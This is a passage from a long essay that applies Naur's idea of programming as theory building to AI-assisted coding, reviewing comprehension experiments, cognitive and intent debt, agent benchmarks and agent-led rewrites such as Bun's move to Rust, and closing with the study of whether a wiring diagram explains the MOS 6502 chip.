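In the cases so far, somebody usually had the theory of a program and then left, forgot it or failed to pass it on. Those causes don't apply when a programmer has just asked a chatbot for some code and pasted it into her program, since nobody has left and she has had no time to forget. But Naur thought that programmers get their theory by doing the work, and here a machine did much of it. If he was right, she should understand this code less well than code she wrote herself, even though it works.

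If a programmer understood code that AI wrote for her as well as code she wrote herself, that would count heavily against Naur's view, because asking for a program would teach her as much as building it. If she understood her own code better, that would support him less strongly. It would show that people learn a program by writing it, but the strong form of his claim is that nobody can get the theory from a text, and a few minutes with a chatbot's code cannot establish that.

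### Looking for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. They used a crossover design, in which everyone works under every condition, to compare each person's results across conditions. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. Participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' tests. They believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

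The experimenter then planted four errors in each participant's two programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors without any other tools.

| | Own code | Code written with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
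| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Places wrongly marked as errors | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. The results table clearly shows that unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per error as people's own code, though one sentence in the paper reverses this comparison. The difference between own code and chatbot code is much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

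So participants understood the chatbot's code less well than their own, as Naur would expect, but far better than a stranger's. Writing prompts, checking the answers and fitting them into a program apparently taught them a good deal. The chatbot also cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to less than 15, which saved far more time than the 30 seconds participants later lost. But they also missed one error in five instead of about one in nine, and the time saved doesn't help with errors that go unnoticed.

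Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the chatbot's code. Someone can notice that a plus has become a minus without knowing why the program adds those two numbers. Nobody asked the participants to justify a design or respond to a new request, so the experiment tested only a small part of what Naur meant by a theory.

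The programs were also very small, each a single method that a person can read in a minute or two. Three participants saw little or no difference for tasks this small but expected one to appear in larger programs. The chatbot ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on the researchers' own hardware, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to make it faster. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade calculator, it failed on the first attempt all ten times. People who used it for that task therefore had to repair its code, and they probably learned something by doing so. A stronger model would leave less to repair, but Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might be closer to what people expect, and so easier to understand.

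### When an agent writes the program

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot, because it edits the programmer's files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Half had an agent. The other half had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave generic snippets of a few lines but was instructed to refuse anything more, so these students had to write the program themselves.

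The students who used the agent produced more accurate games in less time. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Kind of question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
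| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get 50 percent of the second kind of question right, so the agent's users could barely recognise their own programs. This is the most striking result, but the questions about purpose are more relevant to Naur, who held that a programmer who understands a program can say what each part is for. People can recognise a program as their own without understanding it.

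The questions about changing the code are even closer to what he cared about, and the two groups did equally well on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more plausible is that the agent's users knew how their website behaved but not how the code produced that behaviour. The other is that these questions may have been too easy, which is doubtful because the chatbot users did worse on them than on any other kind.

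Next, the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot this time, and only 16 percent said they had expected such a task. This comes close to Naur's test, in which the people responsible for a program must make a change they did not plan for. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others.

Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. They estimate that starting from a better program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and that understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. This explanation is less certain than the quiz results because the researchers assigned the tools at random but could not assign understanding. Students who understood their code better may also have been better programmers in ways that the background quiz missed. Still, anyone who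 judged these students only by their finished games would have concluded that the agent did no harm.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The chatbot group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

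The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming and had to work out what they meant, compared with one error for the median chatbot user. Shen and Tamkin think this practice with errors explains much of the difference. Five people in Oertel and colleagues' experiment similarly said they knew where to look for the planted mistakes because they had made mistakes while programming.

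The quiz covered the library rather than the programs participants had just written, so it measured knowledge that a programmer needs to form a theory of a program, and only indirectly the theory itself.

### Why the results differ

Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had people work on an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished sooner and their code passed more tests, but they did not understand the code detectably better. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI.

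The first of these had 15 participants and the second had 21, so only a large difference would have been detectable. There is also reason to expect a smaller loss of understanding in Qiao and colleagues' experiment, because the participants inherited the program from somebody else and lacked most of its theory whether or not they used Copilot. Those who used it could miss only what they would have learned by making the changes themselves.

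In the other experiments, programmers seem to have lost more understanding when the tool did more of the work. The loss was small for people who had to work to get code out of a weak chatbot and large for those whose agent wrote nearly everything. But the researchers asked different people different questions, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

Averages can also hide large differences in how people used the AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment let the AI direct their work. These participants could complete their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere.

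### Which habits protected understanding?

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the chatbot users and sorted them into six groups by how they used the chatbot. Twelve people asked only about concepts or asked for explanations as well as code, and their groups averaged between 65 and 86 percent on the quiz. Another twelve came to rely on the chatbot to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged between 24 and 39 percent.

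Some people engaged with the material and still finished quickly. The seven who asked the chatbot only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes on average and scored 65 percent. The four who pasted in the chatbot's code took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. The four who kept asking the chatbot to check and fix their code did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24 percent.

The other experiments point the same way:

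- In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions about their code, against 62 percent for those who let changes through by simply sending the next prompt. Even the careful reviewers did not reach the average of the students who had written their own programs.
- Students who translated the task into technical terms before prompting the agent averaged 74 percent, and those who pasted in the instructions averaged 65 percent.
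- Oertel and colleagues found that people were slower to spot errors if more of their final code came from the chatbot, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts.
- In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the people who understood the program best were those who most often went back to inspect and revise the code.

These results don't prove that the habits work, because participants chose their own habits and some groups had as few as two members. The students who reviewed each file had done better on the background quiz, so they may have understood more because they already knew more. Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation for the students who restated the task in technical terms, because they scored about the same on the quiz as the students who pasted in the instructions.

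Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants typed out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored about the same as those who pasted. If programmers do develop their theory of a program by working on it, typing the code is evidently not the part of the work that matters.

Some people did well after asking the chatbot for explanations, which is also weak evidence against the strong form of Naur's claim, since they learned from written text without a human teacher. But they could ask the chatbot questions, which they couldn't do with an ordinary document. Their success doesn't show whether the AI itself had anything like a theory.

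### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared immature code to a loan, because a team delivers its program sooner but has more work to do later when it changes the code. Programmers call this technical debt. Storey (2026) argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while cognitive debt and intent debt grow.

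Storey describes cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software, and equates that understanding with what Naur called a program's theory. Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. Cognitive debt is in people, whereas technical debt is in the code and intent debt is in the documents, which lack any record of the system's goals, constraints and rationale.

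The council's payroll program could have all three kinds of debt. If programmers have copied the rule about department 41 into six places, that is technical debt. If nobody on the team knows about the union settlement, that is cognitive debt, and if no document mentions it, that is intent debt. A short note would remove the intent debt, but the cognitive debt would remain until somebody read and understood the note.

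Intent debt belongs with the weak form of Naur's claim, because it consists of things that people could have written down. The strong form implies that a team could clear all its intent debt and still have some cognitive debt that reading could not remove. The experiments above did not test this, because participants never received a full account of the reasons behind the AI's code.

Storey's main example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who were building a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. The effect was much like program death, though it didn't meet Naur's definition because nobody had left the team. This is a single story without a comparison group, and student teams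 had this kind of trouble long before AI.

Storey advises teams to record their intent when they make a decision, because it may be impossible to recover later. This is harder when a programmer gives an agent a vague request and the agent decides the details. The programmer may not know there was a choice to make, and so has no reason of her own to write down.

### What practitioners report

Tavantzis, Storey and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. Many writers describe programmers who cannot explain code they added to a product themselves. Code reviewers look less closely because there is too much to read. Programmers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, and some feel anxious or fear that their skills are fading. One writer says that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system.

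These accounts show what worries practitioners but not how common the problems are, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. They searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which people who have had no trouble are unlikely to use. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey wrote a widely read blog post on the subject, and many of the writers may have been responding to it.

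The experiments support part of what practitioners say. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants understood the chatbot's code less well than their own, although both programs had passed the tests. Starr and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which all 12 people who tried to repair Copilot's code found it harder than repairing their own, and three could not finish the task. But none of these experiments followed a team for months, so the fading skills and four-hour repairs that practitioners report have not been measured.

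Practitioners also say that cognitive debt builds up unnoticed. The evidence on this is mixed. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding in Oertel and colleagues' study, 18 gave their own code and the chatbot's code the same score, and 12 scored their own higher. People who gave higher scores tended to find errors faster. Balepur and colleagues found that students had a fair idea of how well they understood their programs. So people can often judge their understanding when asked, although the ratings developers gave in Krüger and Hebig's study had little to do with their scores. At work, though, people may not ask themselves. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants had checked only that the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

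Many of the remedies in the review are sensible but untested. Writers recommend making changes small enough to review, recording the reasons for them, and refusing to add code that nobody can explain. One suggests having the agent quiz the programmer before letting her save a change. Another advises her to type in the agent's suggestions herself to build understanding "through muscle memory", but Shen and Tamkin's results give no evidence that this works.

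Some programmers report gains in understanding. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37 percent of whom said that AI let them do work they couldn't do before. Respondents also described learning new skills with AI and writing down their tacit knowledge to guide the AI's work. If writing down such knowledge becomes common, the weak form of Naur's claim may become less true, because programmers will record more of what they used to keep in their heads. But the survey asked what AI had made possible, which encourages positive answers, and developers who learn a new skill may still not understand the particular program that AI wrote for them.

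### How much understanding is enough?

A good reply to this worry is that teams have never understood the whole of their systems. They use libraries they have not read and copy solutions from websites, and managers have always had to trust work they could not follow. Storey accepts this and asks only that a team share enough understanding to change its software safely. By Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, someone who asks an agent for a script, runs it once and throws it away has no cognitive debt, however little they understood. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were comfortable handing over work that was simple, unimportant or easy to check.

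No programmer needs to understand all of a system. Naur said that the team as a whole keeps a program alive. A programmer who doesn't understand a colleague's part of the system can usually ask him about it, but if an agent wrote that part and nobody studied it, no colleague can explain it.

A programmer also has to judge beforehand how much understanding a task will need. Suppose the newcomer at the council asks an agent to move everybody to monthly pay. She reads its changes to the pay calendar, can explain every line and sees that the tests pass. She understands the change by any reasonable standard, but only somebody who knew about the street cleaners' debt could tell her that she doesn't understand enough.

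## Can an AI agent hold or rebuild the theory of a program?

If a coding agent had the theory of the payroll program, it could have warned the newcomer about the street cleaners. It would matter less that nobody at the council understood the program, because the agent could answer the staff's questions and would never retire.

Agents also provide a test of the strong form of Naur's claim, that a program's theory cannot be learned from its text and documents alone. An agent can read code well but has had no contact with the program's authors, so if it could learn the theory from those materials, the strong form would be false.

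### Is it really a theory?

*Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (Dave, 2025) argues that language models cannot have theories. Dave says programmers get a theory by doing the work, whereas a model only takes in text that other people's work has produced. A model may seem to explain a program and answer questions about it, but he calls this an illusion, because appearing to have a theory is not the same as having one.

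In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Goedecke says he thinks anyone can watch agents build theories. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works, which the agents test and revise. He admits they might be matching the code to similar programs in their training data, or building local theories that are good enough for one change. He is more bothered that agents can't keep their theories and have to rebuild them every session.

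A third view is that anything, human or not, that can explain, justify and change a program has the theory of that program. Goedecke comes close to this view in a footnote, saying he doesn't really care whether an agent's theory is real or "some synthetic equivalent".

Dave supports his view with an analogy from Ryle. A farmer has to dig and lay gravel to make a path, but afterwards he can stroll along it. Similarly, building a theory is hard work, but a person who has one can easily go over any part of it in prose. Ryle distinguishes making a theory from using it. This doesn't imply that only the maker can use it, since other people can walk on the farmer's path.

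Relying on Ryle creates another problem for Dave. *The Concept of Mind* is largely an attack on the idea that intelligence is something hidden behind what people do. On Ryle's account, having a theory means being able and ready to do certain things, so an agent that could reliably do all of them would have the theory. This favours the third view, but it also sets a high standard. Ryle describes a drunk chess player who makes one brilliant move. The spectators would put it down to luck if he couldn't repeat or explain it. Similarly, one good answer from an agent is weak evidence that it has the theory.

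Dave could reply that Naur defines a theory as knowledge that "a person must have", so whatever a machine has can't be called a theory. But this wouldn't matter to the council as long as the agent gave the right warnings. Dave's claim that models don't do the work is also outdated, because agents now run programs, see them fail and try again, as Monperrus's logs showed.

Goedecke's complaint about memory fits Ryle's account better. Ryle compared having a theory to having a pen, and an agent has the pen only until its session ends. If only agents maintained a program, it would die, in Naur's sense, at the end of each session, and somebody would have to revive it at the start of the next. That might be tolerable if revival took minutes and the agent arrived at the right theory each time.

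### Explaining what code is for

Naur took the monitoring system programmers' skill at finding faults as a sign that they had the theory of the program. Goedecke often races agents to find a fault, and says the agents sometimes win. He has also seen them answer questions about a system correctly. He finds them good with ordinary kinds of program, such as servers that store and retrieve records, but can believe they might struggle with a truly weird one.

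This is one engineer's experience, and he also rejects most of what agents give him. About 80 percent of their attempts don't fit his understanding of the system, often because the agent didn't account for something he knows. Only about a tenth of their output ends up in the changes he proposes.

Agents can probably learn a lot from a program's names and conventions. Given the payroll program, an agent would recognise the pension contributions and see that one line drops the cents for department 41. With a staff list, it could work out that department 41 was the street cleaners. It could not learn about the settlement from the program text.

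### Recovering the reasons

An agent that has only the text is no better placed than the newcomer who guessed that the council once paid its cleaners in cash. It might do more harm if it states such a guess confidently and nobody checks. Tests that agents write carry a similar risk, because an agent may assume that whatever the program does is what it should do. If the newcomer moved everybody to monthly pay and asked an agent for tests, the agent might well write one that requires twelve roundings a year.

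But the agent can use more than the program text. The council could give it twenty years of minutes and letters, which it could search in an afternoon. Few newcomers would search those records before editing a pay calendar. An agent might also have found the justification that reviewers of the Ariane software missed. More of a program's theory may be in writing than its programmers realise, but searching helps only with reasons that somebody recorded, so it bears on the weak form of Naur's claim.

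This ability has the least evidence of the three. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly score the changes agents make, and a change can be right even if the agent could not justify it.

### Making changes that fit the design

The benchmark closest to Naur's distinction between extending a design and patching it is FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how they built it. More than 20 developers wrote tasks based on open-source projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. An agent receives a short description of the change and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the rest from the code. The grading is meant to show whether the maintainer would merge the change, which means accepting it into the project:

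- The maintainer's tests check that the change works, and the project's existing checks must still pass.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the change shows nothing.
- A scope check rejects a change that touches the wrong files or is too large.
- A language model compares the change with the maintainer's written criteria for design and readability.

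The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers. A change that fails any of these scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted share of the points.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, the agent sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, the first line would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer had treated this as a flaw that must be fixed before merging. Naur would have recognised the problem, since this version and one that sends every line through the function both behave correctly, but only the second extends the design.

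Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, with 43 percent more blockers and larger changes. It puts more weight on thoroughness, or doing what a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a task points out a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score of the eight models, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. Grok 4.7 was a distant third with 28.6 percent, and Kimi K3 was last with 17.7 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

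Since a change that fails any blocker scores zero, the new model must have passed every blocker in at least about half its attempts. A good programmer new to these projects would probably fail some of the tasks too. The standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80 percent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project originally accepted, and its reviewers often found cases that the original solutions had missed.

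For the strong form of Naur's claim, the differences between models matter more than the top score. All the models work from the same code and guidelines, so when a stronger model passes a task that a weaker one fails, the text must have contained the necessary information, unless the stronger model learned about the project in training. That is possible because the projects are public. Still, many failures that look like the result of missing information seem to come from the model's inability to use the information it was given. When every model fails a task, either could be the cause.

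The maintainers put into words what makes a particular change fit their design, but each task took them more than a working week. This supports the intermediate claim that writing down a whole theory is possible but takes too much work.

In May 2025, Microsoft began using GitHub Copilot's coding agent for daily work, rather than a benchmark, on .NET, a multimillion-line platform for running programs. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent proposed 878 changes in ten months, and the project merged 535. Its success rate was 84.7 percent for removing and cleaning up code and 54.5 percent for making it faster. The agent was good at well-defined mechanical tasks and poor at architectural judgment. Current models are stronger, but Naur would have predicted this pattern, because architectural judgment depends most on the theory of the program.

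### Writing a theory for an agent

Because agents forget, many programmers now keep a file of instructions in the project for the agent to read at the start of each session. These files are a direct test of how much a written theory helps a reader who has never met the people who wrote it. Daily.dev reports that an agent's success rate on .NET rose from 41.7 percent to about 71 percent once it had proper setup instructions.

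That is a much larger gain than human maintainers got from documents in the experiments of Tryggeseth and of Arisholm and colleagues. But it comes from a comparison over time, not a controlled experiment, so the team may also have become better at choosing tasks, or the model may have improved. Setup instructions also sound more like directions for building and testing a program than reasons for its design. Somebody could always have written such directions down, so the gain supports only the weak form of Naur's claim. The agents in FrontierCode also get a project's guidelines, and the best of them still lose about half the points.

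A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without an account of the program's rationale, ideally the payroll programmer's casebook of past requests. If agents that had read the casebook noticed the trouble with monthly pay, but agents with only the code did not, the casebook would have conveyed the kind of judgment that Naur thought documents couldn't convey.

An agent could also write its own notes at the end of a session. It then wouldn't have to start from scratch in the next one, but any mistakes in the notes would carry over. If it wrongly noted that the council used to pay its cleaners in cash, it would treat that as fact in the next session.

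Goedecke expects more from agents that can change their own weights as they work, or that can keep weeks of work in context. A company could then copy an experienced agent as often as it liked, which it can't do with an experienced programmer. The theory would survive as numbers that nobody can read, so people would depend on the agent to explain the program, much as group B depended on group A.

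### Bun and the Copilot runtime

Engineers used agents to rewrite several large programs in 2026. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Zig leaves it to programmers to release memory that a program has finished with, and Bun leaked memory or crashed when they got this wrong. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used. The work went roughly as follows:

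1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's habitual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide.
2. Agents went through every data structure, worked out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table. Other agents reviewed the table, and Sumner read it over.
3. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. Two more agents looked for mistakes in each translation.
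4. Agents fixed the errors that the compiler found, and then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed.

Up to 64 agents worked at once, at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner and his team still had the theory of Bun, so it was not a dead program. They chose the approach and could recognise a bad result. The tests supplied much of what else was needed, with more than a million checks of what Bun should do. Because the tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, they worked just as well on the new program.

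The agents did rebuild some of the theory themselves. The table of memory lifetimes recorded facts that programmers had previously needed to work out or remember, and the agents got them from the program text. This is evidence against the strong form, but only for knowledge of the program's internal workings, which a reader can check against the code. The agents did not need to discover anything like the union settlement.

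Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since repaired. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In another case, an agent had used 64 as a temporary stand-in for a larger number and said so in a comment. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which a million checks had not tested.

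The new program keeps the structure of the old one so that the team can go on maintaining it. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. If he is right, the team replaced nearly all of the program's text in less than two weeks and kept its theory of the program. That would illustrate Naur's view that a program's theory is distinct from its text and matters more.

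GitHub's rewrite was larger. The Copilot runtime is the software that runs the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the cost at about $120,000 plus roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

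The runtime was alive too. The team replaced it one component at a time and published 135 releases during the migration. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, with both automated tests and human review. However, Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The team presumably still knows what each component is for and how they fit together. But if an agent solved a problem in its own way inside a component that nobody read closely, no one has the theory of that part.

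In both projects, the old program served as a detailed description of what the new one had to do. The developer who moved the JavaScript engine of the web browser Ladybird to Rust required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. According to his account, quoted in Willison (2026), he directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts and finished about 25,000 lines in two weeks.

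### When the authors have gone

None of these rewrites shows that agents can revive a dead program, since people who knew the software directed all of them. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher van Deursen criticised a Microsoft job advertisement that aimed for "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun's rewrite went faster than the advertisement's target, so speed no longer looks like the obstacle. But van Deursen was worried about government and finance, where old systems often lack the available author and thorough tests that made Bun easy to rewrite.

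For a recent benchmark, researchers at Berkeley took the programs behind 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part of each that contained the paper's main contribution. An agent had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases and GPT-6 Astra in 22. To succeed, an agent has to understand the surrounding program well enough to fit new code into it, with nobody to ask.

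This is good evidence that agents can learn enough from a text to make a difficult change. It is weaker evidence that they recovered the authors' theory, because an agent could win with a completely different method. The goal was also clear and measurable, whereas the hard part of working on a dead payroll program is finding out what the goal is.

### Should teams now start afresh?

Agents have weakened the objection, suggested by the American government's experience, that Naur's advice to start afresh is expensive to follow. According to Engineer's Codex, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2000 that rewriting from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, but companies now do it in weeks. Shopify, for example, had six engineers rebuild its Shop app in 12 weeks.

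But Bun's rewrite was closer to a line-by-line translation than to the fresh start Naur recommended, and it succeeded because the agents followed the old text closely. Engineer's Codex says that an existing program serves as a specification, and that its hidden behaviour is "exactly what agents miss". A translation would keep the rounding for department 41, which would be lost in a fresh start.

Agents make rewriting easier, but they also remove the best reason for Naur's advice to rewrite, which was that people who write a program end up with its theory. If agents write the new program, the council's programmers may understand it no better than the old one.

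Rewriting could still help the council if it used the new program to study the old one. An agent could write a clean payroll program from the written requirements, and the council could run both programs on every past payday it has records for, instead of on a few new ones. This would also reveal rules that apply only at Christmas, and the differences for department 41 would first appear at the time of the settlement. The agent could search the minutes from the month the differences began, and if it found nothing, somebody could ask the union.

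## Does a complete wiring diagram of a system explain how it works?

The programmers who wrote the payroll program named its parts, and those names help later readers. A wiring diagram of a computer chip has no such hints, but it can show every component and connection. If the diagram were enough to explain the chip, a reader could get a system's theory from a description that omits its designers' reasons, and the strong form of Naur's claim would be hard to defend.

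In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether a complete wiring diagram would explain the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. They chose a processor to learn about methods for studying the brain. Many neuroscientists hope that bigger datasets, including complete maps of the brain's wiring, will lead to an understanding of it, but they couldn't check whether that understanding was correct because nobody knows how the brain works.

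Engineering students learn how a chip like this works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, or the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this description.

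### Rebuilding the chip from photographs

The designers' paper plans for the 6502 were long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, and Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* adds that people rarely remember exactly what they did more than 30 years ago. So three enthusiasts, Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman, reconstructed the wiring diagram from the chips themselves. They dissolved the casings in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Photos of MOS 6502D*, the project then stripped off the upper layers, photographed what lay beneath, and traced the shapes in the aligned pictures. From these shapes the team derived a netlist, a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. The photographs did not show another 1,018 transistors of a simpler kind, so the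 team inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

In *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, James, Silverman and Silverman report that the model was correct as soon as they finished the tracing. It could run Donkey Kong, although the simulator only works out which switches are on at each moment and contains no information about what they are for. It is therefore possible to reproduce a system's behaviour without having its theory. Similarly, someone can copy the payroll program onto a new computer and reproduce its behaviour perfectly without learning anything about the street cleaners.

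Understanding the chip took further work. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists some of what the enthusiasts did next, including naming all 256 instruction codes, describing the part of the chip that decodes them, and working out the timing of its data paths.

### Removing one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the game's first frame.

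| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one count must be slightly off. The chip's transistors do general jobs such as adding, and none is specifically for Donkey Kong, though the last row seems to include some that are. A transistor is in that row because one game happened to need it during start-up and the other two did not.

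Somebody could study the payroll program in the same way, by deleting one line at a time and checking whether the payslips still print. Nothing prints without the line that opens the staff list. But the payslips still print if the line that rounds down pay in department 41 is deleted, so this test would wrongly count that line as doing nothing.

### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording also tried six methods that do not involve damage:

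| Method | Result | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring and position | Groups that matched jobs such as storing data or inverting a signal | The groups do not show how the parts work together |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | None of the five examples had a direct role in setting the brightness |
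| Look for coordination among 64 transistors | Pairs seemed almost independent, but the whole group did not | Neurons give much the same result, although the chip's interactions are far simpler |
| Average the activity within each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
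| Summarise all the activity as six signals | Signals that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Knowing that a chip has a clock says little about how it processes information |

Some of these findings are true, but a researcher who didn't already know how the chip worked could not have told them apart from the misleading ones. The brightness result is the clearest example, because it looked just like evidence that neuroscientists use to say what a brain cell is for.

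### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Neuroscientists do have better tools than these, and Jonas and Kording accept that they tested a "naïve use" of the methods. But the straw man objection doesn't apply to disabling one part at a time, which *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes as the main approach in both historical and modern studies of this kind. If two parts can stand in for each other, removing either one changes nothing. Researchers can remove parts in pairs, but the chip has more than six million pairs of transistors.

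Jonas and Kording also suggest experiments that might have worked. If they had controlled the exact instructions the chip ran, they could have made it repeat a single addition and seen which transistors this needed. And if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. These are good suggestions, but a person who can write an addition in the chip's instruction code already has a fair part of the chip's theory.

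Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between the chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading". He told Science News that the brain evolved whereas a small team designed the chip, that the brain has many spare circuits, and that its wiring changes as it learns. But the spare circuits do not make the methods work much better on a brain. Hu and colleagues describe how briefly silencing a brain region that zebra finches use to sing makes the song break down at once, yet the birds recover if the region is destroyed. A researcher who had done only one of these experiments could easily misjudge what the region does.

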